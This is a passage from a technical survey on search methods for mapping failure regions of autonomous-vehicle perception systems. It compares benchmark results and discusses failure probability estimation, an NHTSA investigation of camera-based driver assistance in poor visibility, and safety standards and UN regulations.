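They define 95% coverage as an F₂ of 0.95. F₂ gives more weight to recall than to precision, so a map that finds every failing point scores 0.95 even if a fifth of its reported failures are false.

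The first test function has two parameters and four equally high peaks near the corners. Averaged over ten runs, LAMBDA stayed above 0.95 after about 1,500 tests, while random search needed around 50,000, 33 times as many. LaMCTS found only one of the four peaks and levelled off at about 0.25. Based on the function's formula, the four failing areas together fill about 0.4% of the space, so roughly 4,400 random tests would hit all four with 95% probability. Random search therefore needed most of its 50,000 tests to trace the outlines of these areas precisely rather than to find them.

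The second function has five parameters and five peaks, and its failing areas cover less than 0.001% of the space. After 50,000 tests, LAMBDA reached an average F₂ of 0.98, while random search had found no peaks. Wu and colleagues ran random search for 100 million tests and estimated from the trend that it would need about 300 million to match LAMBDA. The 6,000-fold saving comes from this estimate. Even 50,000 tests, at 13 minutes each, would take a single machine 15 months.

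TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches several small areas independently, sometimes found all five peaks faster than LAMBDA. But in its worst run, its separate searches kept returning to the same peaks, and its F₂ was only 0.45. A tester who doesn't know how many peaks exist can't tell that such a run is incomplete.

### Why the saving shrank in a driving test

Wu and colleagues also tried LAMBDA on the built-in driving system of a commercial simulator. In the test scenario, the car ahead brakes to a stop while another car approaches from behind in the next lane, so the test car can crash by braking too late or by swerving. The search varied the initial gap to the car ahead and the speed of the car behind. A test counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds. The simulator gave the driving system perfect perception, so the experiment did not test an object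 detector.

A full grid of 10,000 tests took 33 hours and showed three main failing areas. LAMBDA reached an F₂ of 0.94 with 3,000 tests, but random search also passed 0.9 within 5,000. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the failing areas being nearly connected and filling a large part of the space. This fits the limit of 1/p, since a targeted search can save few tests when failures are common. The large savings occurred only on functions where failures were rare.

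### Why optimisers can find more failures and cover less

Even when failures are rare, a targeted search may not cover them better than random search. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, compared random search with optimisers that look for Pareto-optimal tests, which no other test beats on one score without doing worse on another. NSGA-II searches by recombining and mutating earlier tests, and OMOPSO by moving a swarm of candidate tests towards good results.

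The main test system was an industrial valet-parking function with a lidar-based object detector. In the simulated scene, a hidden pedestrian steps into the car's path. The search set the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. A test failed if the car came too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast, and three definitions of failure set increasingly strict limits. Each method completed ten runs of 2,000 tests.

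To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues first ran a grid of 15,625 tests and kept the failing points as a reference set Z. They then averaged the distance from each reference point to the nearest failure that the search had found:

CID = (1/|Z|) Σ (distance from z to the nearest failure found), over all z in Z.

Fill distance records only the largest gap, while this measure averages over all of them. Lower is better for both.

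| Failing share of the grid | Random search | NSGA-II | OMOPSO | NSGA-II with diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.106 | 0.153 |
| 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.326 | 0.243 |
| 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.451 | 0.313 |

Random search had the lowest average distance in every row. In one run with the loosest definition of failure, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found only 89, but NSGA-II's lay close together, like the designs that one-step active search found for nanostructured glass. The optimisers usually found a first failure sooner. NSGA-II needed 1.5 to 4.5 rounds on average, depending on the definition, while random search needed 5 to 10.

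Sorokin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect poor coverage. With m scores, the failing outcomes fill an m-dimensional part of metric space, but the Pareto-optimal outcomes form a surface with at most m − 1 dimensions. With two scores, for example, the failing outcomes fill an area and the Pareto-optimal ones lie on a curve along its edge. They argue that the test conditions producing the Pareto-optimal outcomes also have at least one dimension fewer than the failure region, so even a perfect optimiser would leave most of that region untested.

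The argument holds for outcomes, but it extends to test conditions only if each condition affects the scores. If a detector misses every pedestrian whenever the sun is below 6 degrees, all those conditions tie for the worst score, and the Pareto-optimal conditions fill a region. The argument also concerns the optimiser's final answer, whereas the experiment counted every failure found during the search. The clustering in the experiment therefore comes mainly from the optimisers building each new round of tests from the best results of the last.

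For the repair shown in the last column of the table, Sorokin and colleagues added a third score that rewards distance from earlier tests, and in every round they replaced some of the weakest candidates with random ones. Across the parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits, these changes closed an average of 52.1% of the gap to random search. The repaired search never overtook random search, though under the strictest definition the remaining difference in the parking task could easily be due to chance.

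Between 18% and 27% of the digit task's reference tests failed, which left the optimisers little room to help. In the parking task, random search lost part of its lead as failures became rarer. NSGA-II's average distance was 3.2 times that of random search in the first row and 1.6 times in the last. When 0.4% of tests fail, 2,000 random tests still find about eight failures. If only 0.01% failed, they would usually find none, and an optimiser that found even one cluster of failures would do better.

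These results count against searches for the worst case, not against coverage searches such as ECI. In Malkomes and colleagues' experiments, ECI had better coverage recall than random search. Nobody appears to have run ECI on the parking system.

### Separate families of rare targets

Li and colleagues' later experiments compare a coverage search with both random search and an information-seeking design. They use lists of candidates with known results, so each "test" is a lookup. The targets belong to families, which resemble the separate pockets of a failure region, and the search starts with examples from only some families.

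In the drug task, 132 of 1,040 molecules strongly inhibit a particular enzyme. The search starts with one active molecule and four inactive ones from a single family, meaning molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold. It has 50 tests to find other active ones. In the second task, the goal is to find the 30 superconductors among 672 materials that work at 95 kelvin or above. In the third, the search has 30 tests to find 44 defects that need repair among 150 photographs of cables.

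Information-directed sampling (IDS), one of the rival methods, also weighs value against information. It picks the candidate with the smallest ratio of squared regret to information, so it needs no weight β. The greedy method uses only expected new coverage. Each table cell shows the average number of families or defect types found over 20 runs, then the average number of individual targets. For the drugs and superconductors, both numbers exclude the starting family.

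| Method | Drugs | Superconductors | Cable defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic curiosity | 9.75 / 15.00 | 2.05 / 9.60 | 1.95 / 11.85 |
| IDS | 7.95 / 21.30 | 2.45 / 3.95 | 1.80 / 11.35 |
| Greedy | 2.00 / 13.45 | 1.45 / 8.15 | 1.80 / 10.00 |
| EIG | 7.40 / 7.40 | 2.40 / 2.40 | 1.55 / 9.80 |
| Random search | 5.05 / 5.95 | 1.55 / 1.85 | 1.75 / 8.75 |

In the cable task, the types are the two kinds of defect missing from the starting examples, so no method could find more than two.

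The methods differ most clearly on the drug task. Pragmatic curiosity found almost five times as many new families as the greedy method, which mostly tested relatives of known molecules. IDS found more active molecules than pragmatic curiosity, 21.30 against 15.00, but in fewer families. A tester might therefore prefer IDS for collecting failing images to use in retraining, and pragmatic curiosity for finding out how many different ways the detector fails.

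EIG found exactly one new active molecule in each new family it reached, as expected of a design that spreads its tests without regard to their results. About 15% of its tests found an active molecule, barely more than the 13% of molecules in the whole list that were active. Spreading its tests evenly still helped it reach more drug and superconductor families than random search, but not more types of cable defect.

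The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues' main measure is the share of each family's targets that the search found, averaged over families and over the course of the run. By this measure, pragmatic curiosity's lead over random search and EIG was statistically significant on drugs and cables but not on superconductors. Its lead over the greedy method was significant only on drugs, and its lead over IDS was not significant on any task. The targets were also fairly common, making up 4% to 29% of each list, so these tasks don't show how the methods compare on much rarer failures.

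### Why many parameters weaken a Gaussian process

Targeted search depends on accurate predictions, and a Gaussian process's predictions get worse as parameters are added. Suppose the length scale is 0.3 for every parameter and the tester has run 1,000 noise-free tests across the space. With three parameters, a typical new condition lies about 0.06 from the nearest test, and that test alone cuts the surrogate's standard deviation by about 80%. With ten parameters, the nearest test is about 0.46 away and cuts the standard deviation by only 5%. The surrogate's predictions are then similar for most untested conditions, so ECI and EIG do little to distinguish them.

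More tests would help, but they make the surrogate slower. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed over a minute to propose its next batch once it had 2,000 results. If that time grows with the cube of the number of results, 20,000 results would take around 17 hours per batch. LAMBDA partitions the space to avoid this slowdown. On the five-parameter function, it ran TuRBO separately inside each selected part, so each surrogate fit only a small area.

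Often only a few parameters matter, and a surrogate can learn which ones. GUARD, the method Tu, Suo and colleagues present in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), gives each parameter its own length scale. If road curvature hardly affects the outcome, its length scale becomes long and the surrogate treats tests that differ only in curvature as near neighbours.

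### Dividing the space into safe, unsafe and unknown

GUARD reports where its predictions are too weak to use. Tu and colleagues choose a confidence level a and sort every condition by its predicted probability of failure:

- unsafe, if the probability is at least a
- safe, if it is at most 1 − a
- unknown, if it lies in between.

With a = 0.7, a condition with a 75% chance of failure is unsafe, one with a 20% chance is safe, and one with a 50% chance is unknown. Raising a to 0.9 would make the first two unknown as well.

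The search runs its first 200 tests where the surrogate is most uncertain, as an information-seeking design would. It then switches to the straddle rule. Tu and colleagues tried it on a motion planner in ten simulated scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the hard shoulder, with five parameters each. A test failed if the vehicle came within a metre of another road user.

After 1,000 tests per scenario, GUARD had classified 94% of the parameter space and correctly marked 59% of the failing conditions as unsafe. Five methods that divide the space into boxes, including a coarse grid, correctly marked 15% to 25%. Of the conditions GUARD classified as safe, 5.9% were failures, compared with 16% to 24% for the box methods. The box methods also did well with only one or two parameters, because the test budget allowed small boxes, but they fell behind as the number of parameters rose to five.

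Most of GUARD's lead seems to come from its surrogate rather than from how it chooses tests. When Tu and colleagues replaced the straddle rule with three rules that search for the worst case, the surrogate still found 49% to 52% of the failing conditions, about twice as many as the best box method. They did not fit the same surrogate to random tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much targeting added. They also calculated the true results by interpolating between the points of a fine grid, which smooths the scores and may favour a Gaussian process. Even with only five parameters, the best method missed two-fifths of the failing conditions.

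### Searching in a learned latent space

An image has far too many numbers for any of these methods to search directly. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) first compresses images with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. The space of all possible lists is called the latent space. For traffic signs, 16 numbers replace the 12,288 colour values of each image. The decoder also receives the type of sign to draw, so each generated image comes with its correct label.

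The search picks a random point in the latent space, then moves it in up to 20 small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The decoder turns the resulting point into an image of a sign, which the classifier labels. A clustering program then groups the points where the classifier fails, and each dense cluster is a candidate failure region.

For one traffic-sign classifier, 76% of the images generated by the search caused failures, against 8% of images from random latent points. For a better classifier, the rates were 44% and 1.7%. The largest improvement, 75-fold, was on handwritten digits. But the search runs the classifier about 21 times per image, once per step and once at the end, while random sampling runs it once. In 21 runs, random sampling would find an average of 1.6 failures in the first traffic-sign classifier and the search only 0.76. The search would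 be slightly ahead for the better classifier, and for digits it would find three to four times as many failures as random sampling. The extra runs add little time when the classifier takes milliseconds, but they would matter in a driving simulator.

The method also needs the classifier's gradients, so it isn't a black-box search. A tester without gradients could instead run ECI in the latent space and treat its 16 coordinates as test conditions, much as Sinha and colleagues did with compressed driving segments. But these coordinates have no fixed physical meaning. The tester can't derive a latent-space radius of 0.1 from a sensor's tolerance, and has to inspect a cluster of failures before describing it as "low sun" or "partly hidden".

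The search can also reach only images that the decoder can produce. Speth and colleagues could not train a useful autoencoder on a dataset with 100 varied types of object because its images were blurred. Street scenes with many objects are probably even harder for this kind of autoencoder.

### Which method suits which conditions

The table matches common situations to methods and marks where the evidence involves perception.

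| Situation | Method favoured | Main evidence | Does it involve perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fill several percent of the space or more, or many machines are available | Random search or even spacing | Parking and digit tasks of Sorokin and colleagues; driving test of Wu and colleagues | Partly: a parking system with a lidar detector, and an image classifier |
| The tester needs an unbiased failure rate | Random search | Follows from the sampling | Applies to any system |
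| One failure is enough | Search for the worst case | Parking task of Sorokin and colleagues | Partly: same parking system |
| Failures are very rare and lie in several pockets, and the budget allows thousands of tests | Partitioning, as in LAMBDA | Test functions of Wu and colleagues | No |
| Failures form separate families and the budget is about 50 tests | Coverage combined with information | Drug task of Li and colleagues; CARLA experiment | CARLA only, with four runs per method |
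| The tester needs the boundary between safe and unsafe, with about five parameters | Gaussian process with the straddle rule | Motion planner of Tu and colleagues | No |
| Wide spread matters more than the number of failures | Information-seeking design | KITTI comparison, where the information term alone gave the widest spread | Yes: vehicle detection on recorded images |
| The inputs are images and the tester has the network's gradients | Search in a latent space | Traffic signs and digits of Speth and colleagues | Yes, but classifiers instead of detectors |

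## What does a map of failure regions show about safety?

A failure map records the conditions in which a detector fails. To judge how dangerous those failures are, an engineer also needs to know how often cars encounter those conditions and how the rest of the car responds when the detector misses an object. The map doesn't include this information, and either factor can make a small failure region more important than a large one.

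### Why covered volume is not a failure probability

The volume of a failure region depends partly on the ranges that the tester chose. If a tester extends the fog scale to include denser fog, the region may grow even though the detector and the roads stay the same. The failure probability instead weights each condition by its exposure in real driving, p(x):

P(failure) = ∫ p(x) dx, over all x in F.

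Suppose a tester varies the sun's altitude from 0 to 90 degrees and the density of fog from 0 to 1. The detector fails in 20% of this parameter space because the fog is denser than 0.8, whatever the sun's altitude. It fails in another 1% where the sun is between 3 and 5 degrees and the fog density is below 0.45. In 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet spends 20 hours in the dense fog and 400 hours in the low-sun conditions, which occur for a few minutes at a time on most days.

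| Region | Share of parameter space | Share of driving | Miss rate inside | Driving share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 20% | 0.2% | 0.9 | 0.18% |
| Low sun | 1% | 4% | 0.6 | 2.4% |

Although dense fog makes up 95% of the failure region by volume, 95% of the driving done in that region is in low sun. If pedestrians are equally common in both conditions, the detector will miss about 13 times as many of them in low sun as in fog, even though its miss rate there is lower.

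ECI scores covering a twentieth of the fog region the same as covering the whole low-sun region. A tester who knows p(x) could multiply the failure probabilities in the ECI integral by it, so that the search favours common conditions. But mapping first and weighting afterwards lets the tester reuse the map. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a foggier country, the tester only has to recalculate the weights for the new exposures.

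Exposure, the share of driving that falls within a failure region, is hard to measure, partly because some conditions tend to occur together. If the sun is low in 4% of all driving and pedestrians cross the road in 5% of all driving, multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.2% for both together. But low sun often coincides with journeys to school and work. If pedestrians cross in 15% of low-sun driving, the true share is 0.6%, three times the estimate.

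### Why the share of failing tests is not the failure rate

Suppose an active search runs 100 tests in this example, with 50 in the dense fog, 40 in low sun and 10 elsewhere. The detector fails all 90 tests in the two regions and passes the other 10. The failure rate is 90%, mostly because the search ran most of its tests in the failing conditions, which make up only 4.2% of driving.

Importance sampling corrects for this. It weights each result by p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the density with which the search drew its tests:

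P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

with yᵢ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Dense fog has 0.2% of the driving and 50% of the tests, so each fog test has a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004. A low-sun test has a weight of 0.04/0.4 = 0.1, and a test elsewhere has a weight of 0.958/0.1 = 9.58. The estimate is (50 × 0.004 + 40 × 0.1)/100 = 0.042, which matches the true share. (This assumes that the tests within each region follow the same distribution as the driving there.)

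The estimate depends heavily on the 10 tests outside the two regions. If the detector had failed one of them, the estimate would have risen to 13.8%. The tester must also know q(x). A search that always runs the highest-scoring candidate, as ECI does, doesn't draw its tests from a density, so it has no such weights.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, designed a search that estimates the failure probability as well as finding failures. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process that predicts a failure probability f̂(x) from pass-or-fail results. Each round t has three steps, and each step selects one test:

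1. **Exploration:** choose the condition with the largest σ(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), where α is a constant.
2. **Boundary refinement:** choose the condition with the largest ( f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1 σ(x) ) · p(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(1 − f̂) is the same measure of doubt that BAMS uses, and it is largest at the predicted boundary.
3. **Failure sampling:** draw a condition at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x).

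The exponent 1/αt makes the first two steps start with common conditions and gradually include rare ones. With α = 1, a condition 100 times rarer than another needs 100 times the uncertainty to be chosen over it in the exploration step of round 1, but only 1.6 times in round 10 and 1.05 times in round 100.

If repeated tests always give the same result, the final estimate doesn't need q(x). Moss and colleagues place a 500-by-500 grid over the parameter space, use the surrogate to label each point as failing or passing, and divide the total p(x) of the failing points by the total for all points. This requires no further tests, but errors in the surrogate affect the estimate. For example, if the surrogate misses a pocket of failures, that pocket adds nothing to the estimate. Unlike standard importance sampling, this version isn't guaranteed to be correct on average. When results vary between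 runs, the method instead draws its tests at random and weights the actual results.

On three test functions with known failure probabilities, the estimate was within 1% of the true value after 999 tests. Estimates from evenly spread and random designs with the same surrogate were off by 17% to 58% on two of the functions and 0.3% to 10% on the third. Moss and colleagues also tried the steps separately on a function with two square failure regions, using 90 tests and five runs.

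| Steps used | Share of tests that found a failure | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The share of failing tests ranged from 4% to 71%, even though the true failure probability was the same in every row. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as the full method, but the most likely failure it found was about one-eighth as likely as the one the full method found.

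The main application was a neural network that detects runways in camera images as an aircraft approaches to land. The search varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. For p(x), Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and they gave shorter distances more weight. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, or 57%. The estimated failure probability under p(x) was only 0.58%, so 999 tests drawn from p(x) would have found about six failures.

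The 0.58% is the chance of a miss at one random combination of angle and distance, not the chance of missing the runway throughout an approach. It also depends strongly on p(x), as Moss and colleagues emphasise. Suppose a detector fails only at approach angles above 5 degrees. Raising the standard deviation of the approach angle from 0.5 degrees to 1 degree increases the failure probability from about 0.003% to 2.3%, which is about 700 times as high.

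When the paper appeared, the method was already supplementing the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Its grid suits two parameters, but six would require about 16 quadrillion points. For larger problems, Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive importance sampling, which improves q(x) as results come in. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) adapted this approach to systems that make many decisions in a row, using a q that depends on the system's current state. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate to guide the sampling.

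### When does a detection error cause a crash?

A missed object causes a crash only if it matters to the car's path and the miss lasts long enough to change what the car does. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) measured how long the miss must last. They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios by inserting errors into the list of objects each planner receives. Their search first hid one car at a time to find which ones the planner would hit, then shortened the hidden period as much as possible while still causing a collision. Finally, it restored detections of the car at random, with small errors in position and direction, and kept any change that raised the detection score and still led to a collision.

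The table gives the number of missed detections at each stage. The score combines a standard detection score with a penalty for long gaps, and is 1 for perfect detection.

| Scenario | Misses when the car is only hidden | Misses after refinement | Average position error | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 | 63 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
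| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 | 2 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 70 | 6 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 48 | 1 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

When following another car, the planner crashed only after a long gap in detection. In the left turn, a single miss among 384 detections was enough to cause a crash when the search also added position errors averaging 12 centimetres. Some of these errors gradually shifted a car's apparent position, which misled the tracker. Most of these error sequences scored higher than any result that BEVFusion, the detector the experiment was based on, had achieved on a standard set of real drives. A failure region defined by miss rate would include none of the left-turn conditions.

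Such errors need not be common. Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system so that 100 random draws from a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors caused no collisions in any scenario. Zero collisions in 100 draws is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Under the same model, the dangerous errors were highly likely compared with BEVFusion's usual ones, but small random changes to them often prevented the crash. Each dangerous error therefore seems to lie in a small region of possible errors, and the total probability of that region depends on both its size and the likelihood within it. Sadeghi and colleagues explain that nobody can calculate this total in practice.

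An earlier study, *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022), found a similar problem with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It applied adaptive stress testing to a detector, a tracker and a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. In one scene, the search removed 15 laser points from the front of a turning car at a single moment. The detector still found the car but got its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the network predicted that the car would drive in the opposite direction. A competing method designed to make the detector miss the car removed 112 points.

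Delecki and colleagues then added simulated rain to 123 real scenes recorded in clear weather. In heavy rain, their search found tracking failures in 51% of scenes, compared with 25% for random search. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or misplacing it by more than 2 metres. These percentages count scenes in which a long search found at least one failing sequence, so they don't show how often rain would cause a failure. When the search looked only for wrong predictions, it found a case where a car pulling straight ahead was predicted to turn into the test car's lane. The researchers point out that this could make the test car brake hard unnecessarily, though they didn't connect a planner to check.

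Later work, such as Causal-Fuzzer and the 2025 safety metric from the first section, takes more account of the consequences of errors. But a metric that doesn't involve the planner would probably still miss the left-turn errors, because they are dangerous only with a particular planner and tracker.

### Crashes in glare and dust

Poor visibility has also been a factor in real crashes. In October 2024 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne particles, or did not warn the driver until immediately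 before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more possibly related incidents. Tesla had been developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

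In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for much of what a failure map would contain: the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the kinds of poor visibility the system can't recognise. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to notice poor visibility and warn the driver, and the investigation was still open when the letter was sent.

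We can't calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare or dust. In the letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

A failure map could help with this kind of defect if the car can detect when it has entered a failure region. The car can calculate the sun's altitude from the time and its location, so a warning about low sun is easy to program. Airborne dust is harder to detect, because the car has to recognise it through the same cameras that the dust obscures.

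### What standards and rules ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, for example when a detector works as designed but can't cope with glare. It groups driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk to an acceptable level, for example by improving the detector or restricting where the car may drive. It must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from those it hasn't found is acceptably low.

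Active search mainly turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. It doesn't measure the remaining risk. To do that, the manufacturer needs tests or drives in which conditions occur about as often as they do in real driving. If a fleet drives a million such hours without a new kind of hazardous event, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that these events occur less than about three times per million hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the fleet would need to drive about three million hours without such an event.

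The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also require several kinds of evidence. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. They must also monitor the cars' performance after deployment. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a single performance threshold.

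A failure map could form part of a safety case, but a map made in CARLA would need evidence that the simulator represents real conditions well enough. A June 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a failure search, these limitations could include a lack of lens flare or a sun that stays above the horizon.

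The rules take two legal forms. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that one falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, and the United States, Canada and China voted for that version. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the first as number 185. An official of the responsible UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but UN News reported in June that this would take roughly a month. The rules don't cover driver assistance systems, so they would not apply to supervised FSD.

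### Conditions outside the parameter space

A search can find failures only in conditions that its tests include. If the detector fails in airborne dust but every test in the CARLA scene has clear air, the search can cover the whole parameter space and reduce the surrogate's uncertainty almost to zero without revealing that failure. The runway search had the same limitation because it varied only angle and distance. Moss and colleagues list weather, time of day and different runways as parameters for future work.

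Adding parameters makes the search larger and helps only with conditions that someone has thought of. A tester can look for missing parameters by randomly varying everything else the simulator allows, such as clothing, road surface and parked cars. If two runs with the same x then give miss rates of 0.1 and 0.9, some factor outside x probably matters, and the images may show which one. But this can't reveal the effect of anything the simulator leaves out. Manufacturers have to learn about such conditions from real driving, for example through the monitoring that the UN rules require. A tester can then add the missing condition, such as dust, to the simulator and search again, but by then the detector may already have failed on the road.
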